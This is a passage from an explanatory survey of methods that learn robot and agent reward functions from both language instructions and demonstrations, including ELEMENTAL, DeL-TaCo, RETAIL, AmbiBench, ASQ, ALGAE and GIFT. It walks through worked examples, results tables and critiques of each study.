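| Seconds in total | 8.4 | 7.25 | Down |
| Seconds near the laptop | 1.0 | 1.87 | Up |

The person spends more time on the task than the agent would, and less time near the laptop. The update therefore lowers the penalty for time and raises the penalty for being near the laptop. In the best fit, the laptop penalty is about 1.9 times the time penalty. The learner got the two features from the instruction and the trade-off between them from the demonstrations.

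The threshold of 30 centimetres is still undetermined. Suppose the program used 20 centimetres instead, and the middle route stayed just outside that distance while the direct route spent 2 seconds inside it. The middle route would then be best for any w above 1. A learner that adjusts only the weights would keep whichever threshold the language model wrote, and the weight it found would depend on that threshold.

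ELEMENTAL can change such details in its third stage. GPT-4o receives the feature weights and the average features of the demonstrations and of the trained policy, then rewrites the feature program. In one example, a humanoid had to run as fast as possible. The first program measured forward speed, uprightness and heading, and IRL gave them weights of 0.693, −0.107 and −0.201.

IRL lowered the reward for being upright because the trained robot was more upright than the demonstrator (0.99 compared with 0.94) but slower (0.40 compared with 0.57). The negative weights do not mean that the demonstrator wanted to fall over or run in the wrong direction. GPT-4o then changed the scales and added sideways speed. In the next round, uprightness had a weight of 0.253, and the robot reached a forward speed of 5.04, compared with the demonstrator's 5.67. These speeds are about ten times larger than before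 because GPT-4o had stopped dividing them by ten, which affects any comparison of weights between rounds.

Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL on nine tasks in IsaacGym, a robot simulator, with five demonstrations per task. The table shows six of the tasks. Each score is the best of three runs, and higher is better. "IRL alone" used the demonstrations but no features from GPT-4o, and Eureka used only text.

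| Task | IRL alone | Eureka | ELEMENTAL | Without images | Without revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 | 6.88 | 8.49 | 8.16 | 5.05 |
| Humanoid | 2.13 | 3.78 | 4.70 | 4.49 | 3.65 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.01 | 11.12 | 22.97 | 18.52 | 0.02 |
| Shadow robot hand | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Quadcopter | −1.87 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −1.01 | −0.93 |

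ELEMENTAL beat IRL alone on all nine tasks and Eureka on eight. Its reported average improvement over Eureka is 42.3%, which counts the Shadow hand task as a 100% gain because Eureka never produced a working program for it. Without that task, the average is about 35%.

The version without images still used demonstrations to set the weights, so that column shows only how much seeing the task helped GPT-4o choose features. The images seem to have mattered a great deal for the cabinet and the Shadow hand but hardly at all for the ant, which did slightly better without them on average over three runs (7.03 compared with 6.80). Replacing the images with irrelevant ones, such as a robot falling over, lowered scores on most tasks. Removing the revision stage lowered every score, and normalising the weights and their updates helped on most tasks.

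GPT-4o might have been trained on IsaacGym's rewards, so the researchers also tested modified versions of the ant task. They reversed the order of the observations, reduced gravity, or changed the goal to running backwards. ELEMENTAL averaged 7.41 on the backwards task, compared with 3.51 for Eureka. With reduced gravity, ELEMENTAL averaged 4.35 and Eureka 2.94. These results support the idea that demonstrations help when a memorized reward no longer fits the task, though the averages are rough because each comes from only three runs.

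The demonstrations came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning, so they were probably more consistent than human demonstrations would be. ELEMENTAL also took an average of 168 minutes per task, compared with 68 for Eureka.

### What a person can check in the code

Readable code helps only if someone reads it carefully, and its comments are not always reliable. In GRACE's program for the hopper, a comment describes a "strong bonus" when the first number in the state is negative, but the line below it adds twice that negative number, which is a penalty. Together with another penalty later in the program, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while a value of +1 lowers it by 2. Correcting the comment would not have improved the program's fitness, which depends only on the rewards. The program also refers to its inputs only by number, so a reader cannot tell from the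 code what any of them measures.

GRACE's timer program is easier to understand, and a reader can find cases that the demonstrations probably never covered. If the program finds no digits in the request, it assumes 60 seconds, so an agent told to "set a timer for half an hour" would earn the full reward for a one-minute timer. The program also gives the full reward once the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer has not started. "Set a timer" is ambiguous about whether to start it, but a reader can at least see in the code which interpretation the program uses.

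One of RDA's first programs for the package task contains many choices like these. The program turns the instruction to push smoothly into a target speed of 0.4 metres per second. It also rewards standing upright by comparing the robot's pelvis height with 1.65 metres, which is more likely the height of its head. If the pelvis is about 1 metre above the ground when the robot stands, this term is almost zero whether the robot stands or crouches.

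Omissions are harder to find because there is no line of code to read. The coffee program at the start of this section leaves out the human, as does the mask for "Stay away from the laptop", and a person checking the program would have to notice this herself.

A program may reward the wrong behaviour even if every line looks reasonable. In the package program, delivering the package earns a bonus of 8 and ends the episode. If the package sits still 11 centimetres from the target, just outside the success distance, the terms for closeness and stability alone give about 0.24 per step. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.98, this adds up to about 12 if enough time remains. The robot can therefore earn more by stopping just short than by finishing, like the robot that waited in the doorway. GPT-5's report on one attempt describes a package that came to rest very close to the target but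 never counted as delivered. That report lists different reward terms, so the robot may have trained on another program. An engineer could find this kind of problem before training by scoring both endings with the program.

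## Tasks that neither the instruction nor the examples settle alone

ELEMENTAL took the features of its reward from words and their weights from demonstrations, though a longer instruction could in principle have given the weights too. Three experiments from 2022 and 2023 used tasks that came closer to requiring both sources, so a learner with only the words or only the examples may have to guess.

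Most of the learners in these experiments learn a policy or predict a label instead of inferring a reward function. The reasoning about which tasks fit the evidence still applies to reward learning, because "put the cup in the red container" and "put the cup in the left container" could also be two candidate rewards. The success rates apply less well, because a robot that identifies the right cup can still fail by dropping it.

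### A video and an instruction for a robot arm

In *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, Yu and Mooney (2022) used a method they call DeL-TaCo to train a simulated arm to put one of three objects into one of two containers. An instruction can refer to the object by its name, colour or shape, and to the container by its colour or position. There are 50 ways to refer to an object (32 names, 8 colours and 10 shapes) and 6 for a container (red, green, front, back, left and right), which makes 300 tasks.

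Suppose a video shows a robot arm putting a cup into a red container at the front left. The person giving the demonstration may have wanted the red container, the front one or the left one. In the next scene, the red container is at the back right and a green one is at the front left. The cup now belongs in the red container if the person meant "red" and in the green one otherwise. The instruction settles which container to use, but it may describe the object to pick up in words that were not in the robot's training data. The video can help with those words by showing which object the arm picks up.

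DeL-TaCo converts the first and last frames of the demonstration video into one list of numbers and the instruction into another. The policy receives both lists and the current camera image, and learns by copying 200 scripted demonstrations of each training task. For a new task, it gets one demonstration and one instruction, and acts without further training.

| New tasks | Instruction only | Demonstration only | Both |
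|---|---|---|---|
| New objects, colours and shapes | 17.1% | 20.8% | 25.8% |
| New colours and shapes | 25.4% | 20.0% | 31.6% |
| Two identical objects, and the instruction does not say which | 18.4% | 27.5% | 30.5% |

Having both inputs gave the best result in every row, but the robot still failed most of the time. In the first two rows, choosing an object and a container at random would succeed 16.7% of the time if the arm carried out every choice correctly. A policy trained directly on the test tasks reached only 69.3% and 61.7%, so some failures did not come from misunderstanding the task. The standard deviations range from 2.2 to 5.7 points, and the 3-point gain over the demonstration alone in the last row is within that spread. Yu and Mooney averaged the ten evaluation rounds with the highest scores, which probably inflates every method's score.

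In the first two rows, the instruction fully identifies the object and the container, so a listener who understood every word would not need the video. The gain from adding the video therefore shows how much it helps a robot with a limited vocabulary. Only in the last row are both sources incomplete, because the instruction does not specify which of the identical objects to move and the video does not show how the person chose the container. With the instruction alone, a listener who understood it perfectly would succeed half the time, but the robot succeeded 18.4% of the time, so ambiguity explains only part of its failures.

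The two lists of numbers must also contain different information. An earlier method, BC-Z, trained the video's list to match the instruction's list as closely as possible. Yu and Mooney argue that this makes the two nearly equivalent, so the policy gains little from having both. When they trained DeL-TaCo this way, success on the tasks in the first row fell from 25.8% to 12.5%. DeL-TaCo normally trains each video's list only to be more similar to its own instruction's list than to those of other tasks. Without this training, success fell to 10.0%.

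Yu and Mooney then estimated how many demonstrations an instruction saves. They took the policy that used only a demonstration and trained it further on extra demonstrations of every test task.

| Extra demonstrations per task | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with demonstrations only | 20.8% | 23.4% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 32.9% |

This policy first exceeded DeL-TaCo's 25.8% at 50 demonstrations, so they conclude that an instruction saves about 50 demonstrations per task, or roughly 5,000 for all 102 test tasks. This estimate is rough, because the results for 25 and 50 demonstrations differ by less than their standard deviations. It also depends on the learner. For example, if the person meant the red container, a Bayesian learner could identify the container from just one more demonstration with it at the back right, which would rule out both "front" and "left".

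### Describing a task as a change to another

In DeL-TaCo, the words and the video describe the same task. Goyal, Mooney and Niekum (2023), in *Language-guided Task Adaptation for Imitation Learning*, instead gave a learner a demonstration of one task and a verbal description of how the intended task differs. In one example, the demonstration shows a path to one side of a table, and the instruction is "Go to the opposite side of the wide table".

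Suppose the table is at (40, 10) on a map and the demonstration ends at (30, 10). If "opposite side" means the same distance beyond the table, the new goal is (50, 10). If the demonstration had ended at (40, 30), the goal would be (40, −10). The goal could be anywhere around the table if the robot had only the instruction, and a robot that had only the demonstration would go to the wrong side.

The simple joint rule, which multiplies separate factors for the demonstrations and the words, fails here. A noisily rational person who wanted to reach (50, 10) would be unlikely to stop at (30, 10), so under this rule the demonstration would be evidence against the right goal. The learner has to treat the demonstration as a point of reference, which requires the general form of the rule, which includes the factor P(words | reward, demonstrations).

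Goyal and colleagues do not calculate this probability. In their method, RETAIL, one network predicts the new goal from the old goal, the objects and the words, and another learns a distance d between states. Together they give a reward for moving from state s to state s′:

R(s, s′) = d(s, new goal) − d(s′, new goal)

As in potential shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total is the starting distance minus the final distance. With straight-line distance, a robot that starts at (50, 60) earns 50 by finishing at the new goal and 30 by finishing where the demonstration ended. Potential shaping adds these terms to another reward, but here they are the whole reward, so the learned reward does specify a goal.

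RETAIL's second component adapts a policy. It predicts the action the robot would take in the demonstrated task, then uses the instruction to change it. In the combined version, the robot starts with the adapted policy and improves it by reinforcement learning on the inferred reward.

Goyal and colleagues tested RETAIL on two kinds of task: moving two objects around a small grid, and walking to a point in a room with four objects. They wrote six templates for changes to these tasks and asked online workers to paraphrase some of the resulting descriptions. The robot got no demonstration of the tested task, but RETAIL had trained on 15,000 other changes in each environment, each with demonstrations of the task before and after the change.

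The table shows how many attempts succeeded during a fixed amount of training, as a percentage of the number that succeeded for a robot rewarded according to its distance from the true goal.

| Learner | Moving objects | Walking to a point |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 3% | 0.1% |
| Inferred reward, workers' wording | 68% | 74% |
| Inferred reward, template wording | 87% | 94% |
| True goal, learned distance | 95% | 107% |
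| Inferred reward and adapted policy, workers' wording | 193% | 128% |

The combined method exceeds 100% because its robot starts with a partly trained policy, while the robot given the true goal starts from scratch. The higher score reflects faster learning and isn't evidence that the method identified the task more accurately. With the workers' wording, the adapted policy alone completed only 15.3% of attempts at moving objects and 3.9% at walking to a point.

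Giving RETAIL the true goal removed most or all of the shortfall, so the main difficulty was working out the goal, especially from the workers' paraphrases. The templates guarantee that the words alone are not enough, but the main results include no learner given only the words or only the demonstration, so the experiment does not measure how much each source contributed.

### Two examples that fit two rules

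*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) studied the same problem with sentences. In its benchmark, AmbiBench, a hidden rule labels each sentence X or Y. Every sentence has two features that could determine the label, such as whether it mentions a human or an animal and whether it is set indoors or outdoors.

| Sentence | Label if the location matters | Label if the subject matters |
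|---|---|---|
| The hawk is in the canyon. | X | X |
| The director is in the museum. | Y | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow. | X | Y |

Suppose the first two sentences are labelled examples and the third is the question. The examples fit both rules, so the learner needs the instruction. A clear instruction names the feature, such as to output X if the sentence mentions an outdoor location. An unclear one has the same form, with "category withheld" in place of the feature.

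The researchers compared clear and unclear instructions only with two examples. In a separate test, they increased the number of examples to 20 but always used the unclear instruction. The results therefore cannot show how much a clear instruction would add after, say, five examples.

In the longer test, the two features vary independently. After one labelled sentence, one rule for each feature still fits, and each further sentence has a 50% chance of ruling one of them out. The probability that both still fit after n examples is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or one in eight after four examples and less than 1% after eight.

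With two examples and an unclear instruction, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. However, people got every question right when the rule depended on whether the sentence contained a word like "not", perhaps because they notice negation more readily than other features. The same habit would mislead them if the rule depended on whether the subject was a proper noun, the other feature in those sentences.

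With a clear instruction, people were perfect on five of the six features. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, large models trained with human feedback, did nearly as well. The other models did poorly. They included smaller models trained with feedback and davinci, which has 175 billion parameters but was not trained with feedback, so neither size nor feedback was enough by itself.

In the longer test, text-davinci-002 outperformed the 96 human participants, who did about as well as two plain models, curie and Jurassic-1 Jumbo. All the models fell well short of an ideal Bayesian learner. Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling the best model superhuman, because the participants may have become tired or distracted over 20 questions. Models that labelled sentences well often failed to name the feature they were using, so users often got correct labels without a readable description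 of the task.

The researchers suspected that the feedback data had included unclear instructions followed by examples. To test whether such data could explain text-davinci-002's advantage, they fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts covering four features, then tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar sentences gave no improvement when only one feature varied and the model never had to work out which of two features mattered. RoboReward's altered instructions served a similar purpose by making the model rely on both the video and the words.

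Tamkin and colleagues also tried a more practical case. They showed text-davinci-002 two requests to create cloud storage, both for people with Japanese names, with commands that placed the storage in Japan. When the next request was for someone with a non-Japanese name, such as Margaret Richards, the model sometimes chose Japan and sometimes another region. It chose another region far more often for White American names than for Greek or Indian ones. After one more example with a name of the same national origin, it chose the intended region almost every time.

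### Current language models

The models tested on AmbiBench are several generations old. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tests newer models on a simpler task that allows an exact comparison with Bayes' rule. The model sees a few numbers from a noisy source and predicts the next one. It may also get a description that states roughly where the source's average lies and how precise that statement is.

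Suppose the description puts the average at 510 with a standard deviation of 10, and four numbers with a noise of 60 average 570. The description is as precise as 60²/10² = 36 numbers, so the best prediction is

(36 × 510 + 4 × 570) / (36 + 4) = 516

If the description's standard deviation were 60, it would count as only one number, and the best prediction would be 558.

Nguyen and colleagues measure a description's value as the number of extra examples that would reduce the error by the same amount. The precise description was worth 34.6 examples for the Bayesian predictor, and less than a third of that for each of the five models that answered without reasoning. With reasoning enabled, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian predictor, but reasoning did not help every model. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, for example, made arithmetic mistakes.

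The researchers also tested descriptions that might be wrong. They stated in the prompt that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong and weighted the results accordingly, which reduced its value for the Bayesian predictor from 34.6 examples to 5.0. Nearly all the remaining value came from checking the description against the examples. For instance, if four numbers average 700, a description that gives an average near 510 is almost certainly wrong. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 again matched the Bayesian predictor with reasoning, but the description was worth only about one example to them without it.

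Examples can thus expose a wrong description as well as complete a vague one, such as "Stay away" in Hwang and colleagues' work. But Nguyen and colleagues stated the precision and reliability as numbers, which people rarely do when they give an instruction like "Keep away from the laptop". A model that combines stated numbers well may still misjudge how much information a vague phrase provides.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used more realistic instructions but gave the models no examples. They took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or left them out. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted every version. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks they completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

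A missing constraint is easy to overlook because the agent still finishes the job. Demonstrations may not reveal the constraint either, since a demonstrator who never opens a protected file may be following a rule or may not need the file.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked whether it is ambiguous, but seldom mention the ambiguity when answering it. Adding retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. These documents were not worked examples, so it is still unclear whether examples have the same effect.

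### When a second source helps

*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, under its model, adding to a prompt does not increase the ambiguity of the task on average. But the ambiguity may not fall at all, and a particular addition can make the intended task harder to identify if it happens to favour the wrong one. As in the formal account of reward learning, instructions and examples together identify the task better than either alone only when each rules out a possibility that the other leaves open.

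The robot arm example has two identical cups and six ways to describe the container, which makes 12 possible tasks. A video shows the arm putting the left-hand cup into the red container at the front left.

| Instruction | Tasks that fit the instruction | Tasks that fit the video | Tasks that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put a cup in the red container" | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| "Put the left-hand cup in a container" | 6 | 3 | 3 |

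The second instruction is clear about the cup, but the video already shows which cup to move. Repeating the instruction or describing the cup more precisely would still leave "red", "front" and "left" unresolved.

When the instruction and the examples cover different things, each can make the other more useful. Nguyen and colleagues calculated this effect for an ideal predictor that has to learn five unknown quantities. A description that gives three of them precisely and omits the other two is worth only 3.2 examples at first, because the two missing quantities cause almost all the error. After 100 examples, which narrow down all five, the same description is worth 44 further examples. An equally precise description of all five is worth 106 examples at first and 103 after 100, so the examples don't make it more useful.

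## Learners that say what the demonstrations left open

People can use words to fill a gap in their demonstrations only if they know the gap is there. Hwang and colleagues used a person's command to identify which features matter, but someone guiding a robot arm may not notice that she is neglecting one. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) present Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), in which the robot looks for the neglected feature, names it and asks her to show the task again.

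In one example, a person repeatedly carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and its distance from the laptop varies each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have found it too hard to control everything at once. Her demonstrations could look the same either way, and a learner that assumes she was attending to everything will infer that she is indifferent to the laptop.

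### One level of attention for each feature

The usual noisily rational model has a single number β for how carefully the person acts. ASQ has a separate βᵢ for each feature:

P(trajectory | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the total value of feature i along the trajectory, and θᵢ is how much the person cares about it. If βᵢ is zero, that feature's term is zero whatever θᵢ is. Every possible weight on the laptop then gives the demonstrations the same probability, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not help identify the weight.

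The ambiguity remains even when βᵢ is above zero, because the demonstrations reveal only the product βᵢθᵢ. If all features share a single β, a wrong guess about it only rescales the whole reward, but if each feature has its own β, a wrong guess changes the features' relative weights, so the robot may make the wrong trade-offs.

### Finding the neglected feature

ASQ starts by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If the person is paying attention to the laptop, her distance from it should stay within a narrow range. But a variance that is high for one feature may be normal for another. To account for this, the researchers simulated people attending to every possible combination of features. They generated 20 demonstrations for each combination, then repeatedly drew 10 of them and measured how much each feature varied. This gave two distributions of variance per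 feature, one for when people attend to it and one for when they don't.

The program then compares every possible set of neglected features (16 sets for four features) and picks the most probable by Bayes' rule. It treats the variances as independent. If the observed variance in laptop distance is six times as likely when the laptop is neglected as when it is attended to, each set that includes the laptop has six times the likelihood of the same set without it.

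The robot states the result in a template sentence, such as "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that feature. Robots have often asked people to pick a favourite from several behaviours instead. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) suggests that people may find such questions arbitrary and misleading when the robot chooses them only for how informative they are.

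Finally, ASQ fits the same weights θ to all the demonstrations but assumes that attention differs between the two sets, with β low for the neglected feature and high for the others in the first set, and the reverse in the second.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in each demonstration the person either keeps away from the laptop or doesn't, and either keeps the cup upright or doesn't, in any combination. Attention is either 1 or 0. The best weight for a feature is then the logarithm of the odds that a demonstration has that feature, counting only demonstrations with attention 1.

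| Feature | First ten demonstrations | Five more, focused on the laptop | Weight if all count equally | Weight in ASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the laptop | 5 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| Cup upright | 9 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 1.39 | 2.20 |

When all the demonstrations count equally, the laptop matters only 29% as much as the cup. In ASQ it matters 63% as much, because the learner ignores the laptop in the first set and the tilt of the cup in the second. If the person didn't care about the laptop, the new demonstrations should still vary, and the weight on the laptop would stay near zero.

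However, a feature can be consistent even if the person paid no attention to it. ASQ can detect that a person neglected a feature, but not that two features always go together. In the coffee example from the start, five demonstrations of one route could not distinguish L (keep away from the laptop) from H (stay near the human). Neither distance varies across those demonstrations, so ASQ would infer that the person attended closely to both features and would not ask about either.

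### Tests with simulated people

Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ on a simulated arm carrying coffee. The true reward depended on four features: the distances from the laptop, the table and the human, and how upright the cup was. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five more on the features the robot asked about.

ASQ learned a better reward than methods that asked about random features in all four cases where the person neglected one feature, and it did nearly as well as a version that was given the right answer. It also did better when the person neglected two features, though by varying amounts. Asking helped less when the neglected feature was height above the table, because demonstrations that accounted for the other three features happened to do well on height too.

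The researchers then added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, none of which affected the true reward. They used GPT-5.2 to pick out the features a typical person would care about and limited ASQ to those. ASQ again matched or beat asking questions at random.

These tests favour ASQ because the simulated people behaved as ASQ assumes people do. But the tests may also be harder than real use, because a simulated person who focused on the laptop ignored everything else, while a real person would probably still try not to spill the coffee.

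### Tests with 12 people

The researchers also asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand, and told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions, in varying order. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the rollout condition, it first showed how it would do the task. In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about, which was the distance to the human in one task and the distance to the laptop in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations for each task.

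The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved. They used ASQ's two levels of attention only in the explanation condition, because that was the only condition in which the robot had told people what to focus on.

| Condition | Change in normalised reward | Workload score | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
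| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The explanation condition did significantly better than the other two, although the gain was only about 2% of the full range. The differences in workload and preference were not significant. Some participants who preferred the rollout liked having a specific path to correct, and one who preferred no guidance said knowing what confused the robot meant having to "think a bit more".

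The gain depended on the weighting of the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted them all equally, the change in the explanation condition was −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they used ASQ's weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant, though the explanation condition still tended to do best. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

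Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the learner has to guess what the person was focusing on. This is true of the new demonstrations, but the learner could discount the neglected feature in the first set regardless of what the robot said afterwards. The reported comparisons turn both parts of the weighting on or off together, so they do not show how much of the gain required an explanation.

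After an explanation, most people said they had emphasised the feature the robot named, whereas after a rollout they often misidentified the problem. Demonstrations given after an explanation also varied more on the other features, as expected if people were paying less attention to those. But the average distance from the laptop was almost the same with an explanation (0.380) as without guidance (0.378).

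One reason is that the robot's words were ambiguous. They named a feature but not a direction, as when a person says only "Table". Some participants took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than they had in the other conditions, while others moved as far away as they could. The standard deviation between participants rose from 0.062 to 0.137. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

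### When the robot asks about the wrong thing

The robot in this study always named the right feature, so the results don't show what happens when ASQ names the wrong one. In the example with invented numbers, suppose the robot had asked about the tilt of the cup instead of the laptop. It would then assume that the person had been attending to the laptop in the first ten demonstrations, and because she kept away from it half the time, the best weight for the laptop would be zero. She would have given five more demonstrations of something she had already shown well, and the learner would be wrong about the laptop for the same reason as before.

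The experiments also didn't test whether asking can distinguish features a person neglected from features she doesn't care about. Every participant had heard that all four features mattered, and in the simulation GPT-5.2 was supposed to remove the irrelevant ones before the robot asked any questions. A person who doesn't care about the laptop might still deliberately move well away from it when a robot asks her to focus on it, and the learner would infer a preference she doesn't have. Merker and colleagues propose asking first whether the feature matters, which would take one question and might save several demonstrations.

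### ALGAE: explaining what the reward has missed

ASQ can only ask about features that are already on its list. The method of Peng and colleagues, called ALGAE, uses a language model to add missing ones. It starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal, and repeats four steps:

1. IRL finds the weights that best explain the demonstrations with the current features.
2. The program finds the best trajectory under that reward.
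3. If this trajectory is close enough to a demonstration, the program stops.
4. Otherwise, GPT-4o compares the two trajectories and names one feature that explains the difference. It then writes code to calculate that feature, as in ELEMENTAL.

For example, a robot whose reward depends only on reaching the goal would carry the coffee straight over the laptop. If the demonstration goes around it, GPT-4o might propose distance to the laptop as a feature, and IRL would then determine how much weight to give it.

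Peng and colleagues tested the rewards in small grid worlds and on a simulated arm. The table shows the results after they moved the relevant object, scored from 0 (the worst trajectory) to 1 (the best).

| What the person cares about | ALGAE | GPT-4o lists features, IRL weights them | GPT-4o chooses features and weights | IRL on the raw state | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a stove (grid) | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
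| Reaching water (grid) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Distance from the laptop (arm) | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above the table (arm) | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Upright cup (arm) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance from the human (arm) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

IRL on the raw state often did no better than chance, and otherwise only slightly better. GPT-4o did much better from the task description alone, but it tended to include irrelevant features. Comparing trajectories helped most with the laptop feature. It made little difference for the human feature, where ALGAE only tied with GPT-4o's own reward, although the paper reports that ALGAE did best on every feature. ALGAE also outperformed GPT-4o's rewards on three tasks with Spot, a real robot, in a room cluttered with irrelevant objects that GPT-4o could include in its rewards.

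The third step used information that a robot in a home would not have. To decide whether a trajectory was close enough to the demonstration, the program compared the two on the true features, including the one that GPT-4o was supposed to discover. The comparison did not reveal the feature's name, but it determined whether the program kept looking. Peng and colleagues say that ideally a person would make this judgement.

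### GIFT: describing the intent behind a demonstration

A feature such as distance to the laptop doesn't help a robot when the next table has a tablet instead. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to describe the purpose behind the demonstrations, so that the learned reward can apply to objects the robot has never seen.

GPT-4o first compares the person's trajectories with default ones, such as the shortest path, and writes down what she probably wants. If she packed a paintbrush, the intent might be "pack art supplies". GPT-4o then matches each new object to one from training that plays the same role, or labels it a distractor. For example, it matches modelling clay to the paintbrush and labels a toothbrush a distractor. The unchanged reward function then scores a trajectory with the clay as if the robot were carrying a paintbrush.

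The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects, and none of the test objects had appeared in training for the same task. They measured how often the reward ranked two trajectories correctly. GIFT did 20% better than the next best method on packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and 7% better on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods matched objects by their appearance, by their names, or by asking GPT-4o without a stated intent.

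Matching by appearance and matching by name both wrongly treated a toothbrush as similar to a paintbrush and a paper ring as similar to a diamond ring, and both missed the clay. Using the correct answers to choose the similarity threshold did not fix this, because when the toothbrush is rated more similar than the clay, any threshold that includes the clay also includes the toothbrush. Without a stated intent, GPT-4o often failed to recognise that a new object was relevant. On a real robot arm, GIFT also correctly favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone with the valuables.

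### What would catch a wrong explanation

A language model's explanation of a person's demonstrations can be plausible but false. ALGAE tests each explanation by checking whether IRL can reproduce the demonstration with the proposed feature. If GPT-4o suggests distance to the apple when the demonstrations had nothing to do with the apple, the robot's trajectory will usually still be wrong, and the program will request another feature.

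This test cannot detect an explanation that fits the demonstration by coincidence. Suppose the person wants the robot to stay near the human, but GPT-4o attributes her route to the laptop. IRL gives the laptop a positive weight, the robot takes the route she demonstrated, and the program stops. Comparing the two trajectories on the true features would not reveal the error either, because the trajectories are identical.

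In that case, the choice between L and H depends entirely on what the language model predicts people usually want. If it rates L 20 times as likely as H, someone would have to move the laptop beside the human and then give three demonstrations that stay close to both to bring the odds back to about even. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's predictions match what the person wants.

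GIFT has less protection against a wrong explanation, because nothing tests the intent against the person's behaviour before the robot uses it. The researchers checked that GPT-4o's descriptions were closer in wording to the true intent than a generic sentence was, but similarly worded sentences can still differ on an important point. They also ran the matching of objects ten times and took the most common answer. This reduces random matching errors but doesn't correct a wrong intent, because all ten runs used the same one.

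It is also uncertain how general the intent should be. Keeping coffee away from a laptop fits "avoid this laptop", "keep liquids away from electronics" and "keep hot things away from expensive things". GIFT prompts GPT-4o to name categories instead of objects, so part of the generalisation comes from the researchers rather than the demonstrator. Amin and colleagues note that the level of generality can vary unpredictably, and that GIFT cannot yet measure its confidence or decline to answer.

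They also prove a limit on the error that the matching of objects can introduce:

|error| ≤ L × Σ (1 − K)

The sum runs over the steps of the trajectory. K is the similarity between the new state and its match, from 0 to 1, and L limits how quickly the learned reward can change as similarity falls. But K measures similarity under the inferred intent, and the error is relative to the learned reward, not to what the person wants. If GPT-4o infers the wrong intent and every object matches perfectly under that intent, the bound is still zero.

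The person could catch many of these mistakes herself, because an explanation like "Keep liquids away from electronics" is much easier to check than a list of weights. But neither ALGAE nor GIFT shows her its explanation. Other papers have tried to involve people. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein) uses explanations to verify and improve a learned reward. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), the language model can ask the person when it is uncertain about her preferences. That would not help when the model is confident in a wrong explanation.

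ASQ has the robot ask the person questions, but its filter can exclude the right one. The prompt instructs GPT-5.2 to discard a feature if it is unclear whether the feature matters. If someone wants her coffee kept away from the apple, the robot would therefore probably never ask her about it, however much the distance between the two varied in her demonstrations.

Showing her the explanation might not be enough either, since she could want the arm near her and still find "keep the coffee away from the laptop" reasonable. A better check would be to show her a scene where the two explanations lead to different behaviour, such as one with the laptop beside her, and ask which route she prefers.
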